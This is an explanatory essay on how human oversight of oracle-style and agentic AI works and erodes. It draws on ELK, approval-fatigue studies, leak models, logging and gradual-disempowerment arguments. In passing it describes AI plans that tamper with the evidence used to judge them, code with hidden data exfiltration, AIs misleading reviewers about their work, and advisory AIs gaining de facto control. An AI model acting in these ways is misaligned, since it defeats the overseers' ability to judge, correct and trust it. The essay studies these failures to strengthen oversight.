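Sometimes a plan interferes with the evidence that people would use to judge it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that operates the machinery in a vault to protect a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of commands and predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each. People can't follow the commands, so they judge each sequence by the predicted video. The video ends with a diamond on the screen whether the commands stop a thief, swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera.

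The finance director does something similar when she approves a plan because it should improve next month's accounts. The accounts would improve whether the plan led customers to buy more blades or had the firm record next year's sales early.

More cameras would help. Christiano and colleagues recommend them but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around them all. They also think people would be in a dangerous position if they had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

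The researchers would rather ask the AI. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after somebody has tampered with the camera, its calculations must contain information about the tampering. The researchers would therefore train an extra part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it would still answer truthfully in harder ones.

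Training could produce a reporter that translates what the AI has worked out into terms people understand, or one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If the trainers use 1,000 simple cases and judge them all correctly, both reporters get perfect scores. If the trainers misjudge ten of the cases, the honest reporter loses ten points and the one that imitates people loses none. In a hard case, where nobody could see the tampering, the imitator reports that the diamond is safe.

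*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later work from the Alignment Research Center, proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the camera shows a diamond. Researchers would then test whether the same reason explains the picture in a new case. They would not need to know how the thief had faked the picture. At the kitchen firm, this method would flag an unusual cause of higher profit even if the director had never heard of that kind of fraud. It might also flag an honest new idea, and she wanted new ideas from an oracle.

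A human operator has some protection that people watching a video lack. She can go to the warehouse and count the blades, and if the plan requires false dates on invoices, she has to type them herself. An oracle that chose plans to win her approval would tend to avoid tricks she would have to perform, but it would then have fewer tricks to choose from.

### What people can check without understanding

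The operator can sometimes find out whether an answer is good without understanding it. A program can check some answers exactly, and people can test others on a small scale. The rest have to be right the first time, because a failure would do too much damage or be impossible to reverse. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* puts advanced AI itself in this group, arguing that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal.

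| Kind of answer | Example at the kitchen firm | What can catch the harm | What may slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly checkable | The shortest delivery route | A program | Anything the definition leaves out, such as drivers' breaks |
| Testable on a small scale | A price rise, tried in one town | The results of the trial | Harm that comes late or only at full scale |
| Right the first time | Selling the warehouse, or publishing a design | Somebody's judgment beforehand | Whatever that person doesn't understand |

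The wording of a request can move it from one row to another. The answer to "Which coating lasts longest in this test?" can be checked exactly, while the answer to "Which coating should we use on every blade we sell?" may take years of trials to check. Splitting a large question into checkable parts, as Armstrong and O'Rorke recommended, also helps, though somebody still has to judge how the parts fit together.

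Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm's oracle proposes 1,000 harmful plans. A program can check 600 of them, the firm can try out 300, and the other 100 have to work the first time, so the director has to judge them without a trial. The program misses 1 percent of the plans it checks, the trials miss 10 percent, and the director misses 60 percent, so 6 + 30 + 60 = 96 harmful plans get through. That is close to the one in ten assumed earlier for a careful operator, but nearly two-thirds of the 96 come from the 100 that the director judged. A perfect program would reduce the total only from 96 to 90.

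Programmers who use AI agents have already moved much of their checking from people to programs. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, examined 50 published "loops", which are reusable instructions for an agent to work, check its result and try again. Macedo ranks exact tests first, followed by fixed rules, delayed results from real use and the opinion of another AI. A person's approval comes last because Macedo counts it as supervision, not verification. Exact tests or rules were the main check in 35 loops, an AI's opinion in 11 and a person in one. People publish loops for tasks that suit automation, so we can't use the collection to estimate how many business decisions a program could check. But it suggests that programmers usually avoid relying on a human reader when they can.

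### More than anyone can read

People may be unable to check a plan in full, given how much AIs now produce. Romero reported that the attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading ten pages an hour would need 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work, to read it once.

Without a program to check the proof, mathematicians could at least have treated the result as uncertain until someone had read it. But a firm loses money while it waits for someone to read its business plans.

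An AI can also write software faster than anyone can read it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI translates the kitchen firm's ordering system, 200,000 lines of code, into another programming language in five working days, with one engineer supervising. If the engineer can carefully read 400 lines an hour, eight hours a day, they can read 8 percent of the code in that time. Reading all of it would take more than 60 working days.

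A translation is well suited to automatic checks, because people can run the old and new programs side by side and compare the results. Such tests find places where the new program fails to do what it should. They are much worse at finding extra behavior that a misaligned AI might hide in the 200,000 lines, such as sending a copy of the customer list elsewhere under conditions that nobody thought to test.

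### Approving a plan before it runs

People may judge a plan poorly even when it is short enough to read. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant, built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, first wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

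When people got involved, they often fixed flawed plans and wrong actions, which improved the results. But getting involved didn't make them better at knowing when to trust the assistant. The study by He and colleagues gave participants credit for trusting a fully correct plan or distrusting a flawed one. Three of the six original plans had flaws, so someone who trusted them all would have been right half the time. The researchers think flawed plans misled people by sounding plausible. Checking took a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

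Nobody had designed these flaws to escape notice, and the participants knew exactly what each task required. A harmful plan from a capable AI should be harder to catch. But a finance director knows finance better than most people know an unfamiliar booking system, and she has more at stake than a participant in a simulation. It is still worrying that people can correct a plan without learning when to trust it, because a director who has just fixed two mistakes may be too confident that there isn't a third.

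The director could ask another AI for a second opinion, and Macedo recommends using a different model from the one that did the work. But the verdict would still be only an opinion, and Macedo cites surveys which found that AI judges are biased and sensitive to how a request is worded. She might get one answer by asking whether the plan is safe and another by asking what is wrong with it.

Even a good judge has nothing definite to check for some goals. Macedo's example is writing a Nobel-worthy novel, which an agent can't pursue in a loop because no repeatable test can establish that it has finished. Many large business decisions, such as whether to bring out a new range of knives, are similar. An AI can offer another opinion, but the director still has to decide which opinion to trust.

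### People who talk

Even if nobody objects to a plan when they read it, somebody may notice the harm while carrying it out. A warehouse worker can mention odd deliveries to his wife, and an accountant can call the bank. An oracle's plan usually gives more people this chance than an agent's, because people must do work that an agent would do itself.

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, estimated how quickly large secrets leak in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). In his model, the chance that somebody has exposed a secret after t years is

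L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that each of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the FBI's unreliable forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. He deliberately chose a low figure, about four in a million.

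At that rate, a secret known to 100,000 people has about an 81 percent chance of coming out within five years. If 1,000 people know it, the chance is 2 percent. For ten people over one year, it is about one in 25,000. Leaks would therefore protect well against a plan that needs many thousands of people, but hardly at all against one that needs only a finance director and her assistants.

The formula's estimate is based on only three cases, all secrets that were exposed, so it includes nothing from secrets that people have kept. The model also treats everyone as equally likely to talk, although the person who finally does so is often unusual. And the formula goes wrong if the group shrinks. With 1,000 people, the chance of exposure after ten years is about 4 percent. If only 100 of them are still alive by then, using 100 in the formula lowers the answer to 0.4 percent, even though the chance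 that the secret has already leaked cannot fall. Adding up the risk year by year avoids this error.

For the kitchen firm, the value of p matters more than the exact formula. Grimes studied people with strong reasons to keep quiet, such as intelligence staff who could go to prison for talking. The firm's employees haven't promised to keep anything secret. If each of 20 employees had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting something harmful, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 17 percent. At Grimes's rate, it would be less than one in 10,000. Nobody has measured the rate for people carrying out an AI's plans.

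People can expose a plan only if they recognize that it is harmful. Everyone who helped build and share the fusion generator would have talked about it proudly, because they saw no harm in it. A leak also has to come early enough to prevent harm. A worker who reveals after two years that the firm fitted thinner guards to its food slicers can prevent later injuries, but not the twenty that have already happened.

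### What the records contain

An agent has no family to confide in, but it can leave a much better record than a person. When it works through software designed for agents, each request specifies an operation and its details, and Zhu and Cai note that the service receiving the request can verify who sent it and keep a copy. The kitchen firm could have a record of the recipient, amount and time of every payment, along with whatever the AI wrote when it decided to pay. If the director agrees on a price with a supplier over lunch, there may be no record. The firm can save her conversations with the oracle, but they won't show which advice she followed or what she told the supplier.

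Good records also let investigators repeat events. The researchers who studied Mythos 5 restarted it dozens of times from just before its attack, changed what it knew and watched what it did. Investigators can't do this with a finance director, who can explain her reasons afterward but may have forgotten them or may give more flattering ones.

Zhu and Cai suggest that a limited coding agent, whose changes people can test and compare line by line, may be easier to verify than a more capable AI that operates an account by looking at the screen. People can learn much less from a list of mouse clicks than from a request that names a payment. Zhu and Cai also argue that people should check the result against the task instead of asking the AI whether it succeeded. AIs have sometimes misled reviewers about their work, so the firm should keep the records where the agent can't change them.

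Somebody also has to check the logs. If an agent carries out 10,000 plans a year with 50 actions each, its log has 500,000 entries. At five seconds per entry, a person would need about 700 hours to read them, or more than four months of full-time work. A program can search the whole log in minutes for payments to new accounts or transfers above a certain size. It will find the 400 payments to the fraudster much faster than the director could by searching her memory and email. But it finds only what somebody has set it to look for, and usually after the money has gone. It could miss the thinner safety guard, which the log would record as a saving of $2 per slicer.

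## Whether these safeguards weaken as AI grows more capable

Several writers expect people to read fewer plans in advance as AI improves, which would make logs more important. These writers make a version of the erosion claim, that the safety advantage of an oracle with an operator over an autonomous agent shrinks as AI grows more capable. The advantage could shrink in three ways, each of which changes different terms of R = n × h × s × D.

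| What happens | At the kitchen equipment firm | Terms that change |
|---|---|---|
| Operators stay but check less | The finance director skims plans she used to read | s rises, n rises because she gets through more plans, and D rises if she agrees to larger changes |
| Agents replace operators | The firm gives the AI its passwords | n, s and D all move to the agent's values |
| Society stops needing people's cooperation | AIs take over from the firm's suppliers, bank staff and inspectors | s and D rise because fewer outsiders can refuse or step in, and h may rise too |

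If a competitor switches to an agent, the director's firm stays as safe as before, but fewer firms use an oracle with a human operator. If she starts skimming the oracle's answers, her firm becomes less safe, though it looks the same from outside because a person is still involved at every step.

The oracle's safety advantage over the agent can shrink even as both become less harmful. In the invented figures used earlier, the careful director and her oracle cause 0.1 units of harm a year and the agent causes 50, a 500-fold difference. Suppose a better AI proposes a tenth as many harmful plans, but the director relaxes and lets 40 percent of them through instead of 10 percent. She and the oracle now cause 0.04 units of harm a year and the agent causes 5, a 125-fold difference.

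The operator could reasonably relax her scrutiny if she knew that harmful plans had become rarer. But she mostly knows that nothing has gone wrong lately, which would also be true if a misaligned oracle were waiting for a better opportunity.

### Operators who check less

The best data on approval habits come from programmers who supervise agents. They don't operate oracles, since the AI carries out each command itself, but they also read proposals and decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. (People who reach 750 sessions may have been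 more trusting from the start, so experience may explain only part of the difference.)

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic thinks they had stopped approving every step and were watching for trouble instead. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Neither is quite the same as watching for harm. An interruption also comes after the agent has started work, which may be too late to stop a payment.

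Anthropic also studied agents that other firms built on its models. People played some part in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions without access to reviews that happened elsewhere, so the true figures may be higher.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested attention directly. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and one approval request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. About 17 percent refused early in a session, and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline within a session looks like habit or fatigue, and it doesn't require the AI to become more capable.

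In the harm formula, these testers had an s of 0.86, far worse than the 0.1 assumed for a careful director. They were working on other people's code, and someone handling her own firm's money should do better. People may also read whole plans more carefully than single steps. Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97 percent of requests to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with harm, but an oracle's operator mostly receives plans, so the 39 percent rejection rate may better indicate how closely she reads.

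*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains the loss of attention with what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. The paper describes this as "oversight degrades the overseer". It reviews earlier research and reports no new measurements, and some of its evidence is users' own accounts of losing concentration. But the kitchen firm example supports the point about practice. At the rates assumed earlier, the careful director meets a harmful plan about every two years. If the AI becomes ten times safer, she meets one about every twenty years and may never learn to recognize one.

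Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, a tired operator rewards confident plans that are easy to skim. The training then selects for plans that get approved, and the problem gets worse as the operator pays less attention.

An agent can reach an acceptable answer by a bad method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer fell within the accepted range, and the team thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its work, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Anyone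 who judged the agent only by its answer would have trusted it more afterward.

Passi and Singh argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. They think an overseer needs to know what the AI can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and step in before it does harm. In the products they observed, developers mostly provided ways to step in, such as a pause button, but these are little help if the overseer can't tell when to use them. Fieldwork like this can show how oversight fails, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

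People do keep some approvals on purpose. Macedo examined 50 published loops for coding agents and found that 36 percent include human approval, mostly before actions that are destructive, involve money, or affect live systems or outsiders. Macedo classified the loops alone, and they all came from one public library, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. But if people drop the checks on harmless steps first, less checking need not lead to much more harm.

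An operator can also lose the power to refuse plans even while still reading every one. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Kaj Sotala, kajsotala.fi) imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so in practice the AI is in control. A more capable AI makes this more likely because it builds up a longer record of being right.

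### Agents that replace operators

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tool AIs, which only give advice. The first is that agents have a commercial advantage, because people would rather be driven to their destination than given directions, and a human who has to approve each step holds up a machine that keeps getting faster. The second is that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so it should never do worse than a tool.

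Gwern uses chess as an example of humans going from helping a program to hindering it. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the programs did most of the playing, and people who weren't grandmasters could contribute by choosing well among the suggested moves. From around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now mainly prepare opening moves in advance.

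However, chess results show only whether the team wins. If the finance director rejects a profitable plan because it would cheat a supplier, she reduces profit but prevents harm. A chess program also has no hidden plan for its partner to discover. The chess record is therefore good evidence that a person can eventually make a team perform worse, but weak evidence about whether she makes it less safe.

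Anthropic's experiment is a closer parallel. Anthropic ran the 1,053 dangerous commands that testers had reviewed through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89.0 percent. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the check would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share to 89.6 percent. The testers were also less likely to refuse the commands the check missed (5 percent) than those it caught (15 percent).

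Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make the check the default. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe, but noted that the check still missed 11 percent. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

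Evidence from other fields is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' biology study, novices often held the AIs back, much as people came to do in chess. Gwern points out that human error now causes most airline accidents, and he doubts that pilots still make flying safer. But accident statistics don't count the accidents that pilots prevent.

Gwern's other argument is a short proof. Let T be everything a tool can do and A everything an agent can do, including giving advice. If U measures success, then

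max of U over A ≥ max of U over T

because everything in T is also in A. Gwern states what this assumes about learning. The agent needs enough data to find out where acting doesn't help, and it must look far enough ahead for its experiments to pay off.

What U measures matters more for safety. Suppose that for the kitchen firm's AI, U measures only profit. As a tool, its best option is to give advice worth $100,000. As an agent, it can also send false invoices that bring in $150,000 and cost customers $300,000. The agent scores higher on U but leaves customers much worse off. The proof gives firms a reason to prefer agents, but it doesn't show that agents are as safe as tools.

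Gwern adds that agency makes AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to learn from or how long to work on a problem gets better results from the same computing power. An oracle could make those choices too and still produce only answers. It can't act on the world and learn from what happens, but an operator who reports the results of each plan partly makes up for that.

Among programmers, automated checks are already replacing step-by-step approval. Anthropic made its check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from August 14, 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Vorwerck (2026) explains in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run at once. One customer, Gusto, adopted the check because engineers were so tired of approving commands that they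 were starting to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These programmers were already using agents, so we can't infer from their experience how many firms would give up an oracle for an agent.

Falling costs add to the pressure. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs $60 today would cost about 6 cents in five years, while the director's time would be no cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect that any tasks still requiring people will become bottlenecks, which gives firms more reason to automate them.

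### A society that needs fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. Firms need workers, who also spend their wages as customers. If AI does the work, these institutions no longer need people, even though people may still vote and shop.

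Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing everyone else, so they depend less on ordinary citizens. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a government gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If half of all workers strike for a year, it loses 30 percent of its revenue and has to negotiate. If wage taxes supply only 4 percent of its revenue, the same strike costs it 2 percent.

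None of this requires a misaligned AI, because each AI could do what its owner asked while institutions as a whole served people less and less. That would raise h as well as s and D. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that attempts to fix one part can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on the state more than it depends on them.

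Keeping human operators would slow this process, because a director who carries out plans earns a wage, pays taxes and can refuse. But it might not prevent the process. Politicians would be operators with oracles if, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, they still formally made the decisions but asked AIs which laws to pass and how to write them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such scenarios hardly fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. People have organized in the past to change how a technology spreads. They may also act on expectations alone, as when customers ruin a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore cause a political upheaval before AI has replaced many workers.

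This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, but they expect firms that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. The outcome may depend on timing, since a strike works only while employers need the strikers. The share of national income that goes to workers is one sign to watch, and in the United States it has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AIs and how much money AIs spend unsupervised.

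### Cheaper checks, better readers and laws

The falling costs that make agents attractive also make checking cheaper. A firm that can afford one automated check of each plan today could afford about a thousand in five years, if the number of plans stayed the same. Checks can also improve. Anthropic strengthened its check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses in it, and the share of Apollo's simulated attacks that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. But an automated check lowers s for an agent as well as for an operator with an oracle, so it can make both safer while making the operator less necessary.

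Helping the operator read the AI's output, by contrast, preserves the judgment she adds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting programs check whatever needs no judgment, and showing people a finished batch of related changes instead of interrupting them for each one. An operator could also record her own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence her first judgment. These measures need the firm's support because they take time and because people tend to dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

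Laws can require a human operator even when a firm would rather not pay for one, but whether they will do so for weapons is undecided. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported in October that a Peruvian ambassador had proposed negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons, with a draft due by 2028. The following month, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed only that experts will go on drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether to make them legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to opposition from the United States and Russia.

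Even a binding rule could achieve little if it required only that a human approve each target, because an officer who routinely accepts an AI's list would comply with it. Gwern saw signs that work pressure was already leading the people who oversee American drones to give approval without real scrutiny.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to interpret the AI's output, spot anomalies, override it and guard against trusting it too much. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

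At the kitchen firm, the duty would cover an AI that ranked job applicants, but probably not one that set the price of spare blades. The duty is also harder to enforce than a rule about what an AI can connect to, because an inspector can easily confirm that the software has an override button, but not that the person meant to use it is paying attention.

### What happens to each of the four differences

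The director reads at the same speed however capable the AI becomes, but keeping her in every step costs the firm more as the AI improves, until it decides to stop. The signs would be that she spends less time on plans of the same length, or that the AI carries out plans nobody has opened. If the AI is misaligned, her slowness becomes less useful even if she still reviews every step, because a better planner can find more ways to do all the damage in one irreversible step. Investigators would then find more cases in which the harm was complete before anyone could have noticed it.

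The firm can weaken the safeguard of the operator's values by hiring someone more compliant or overruling her. A more capable AI might also weaken it by talking her out of her objections or proposing plans whose harms she doesn't understand. To tell these causes apart, the firm could have her record a decision on each plan before and after hearing the oracle's arguments, and ask independent reviewers which plans were wrong. Capability would be responsible if newer AIs persuaded her to accept more of the wrong plans, while the firm would be responsible if it went ahead with plans she had refused both times.

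As AI improves, the limit on what one person can do creates a bigger difference between an oracle and an agent. Agents get cheaper to copy and better at controlling robots, while the director can still do only one person's work. The firm can reduce this difference by hiring assistants to carry out the oracle's plans, in which case each person who reads the plans would have more of them to read per year. The limit also matters less if better advice lets one person do great damage with very little work. Repeating the laboratory trials with newer AIs would help to show whether this is happening, because if it is, the same number of novices would complete more of the dangerous tasks.

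Of these safeguards, a director's chance of noticing a harmful plan is the most likely to weaken as AI grows more capable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. A firm could use this method to find out why directors miss things, by planting harmful plans from an older and a newer AI and giving some directors five minutes to read each plan and others a whole day. Suppose the directors given five minutes catch 30 percent of the newer AI's harmful plans. If those given a day catch 85 percent, the first group was reading too quickly, and the firm can fix the problem by giving directors more time. If those given a day catch only 35 percent, but nearly all of the older AI's harmful plans, then the newer AI's plans have become too hard for them to judge. Anthropic's testers missed commands that were obviously dangerous, so they had mostly stopped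 looking. To find out whether attentive people would also fail, researchers would need to test them on harms that a capable AI had tried to hide.
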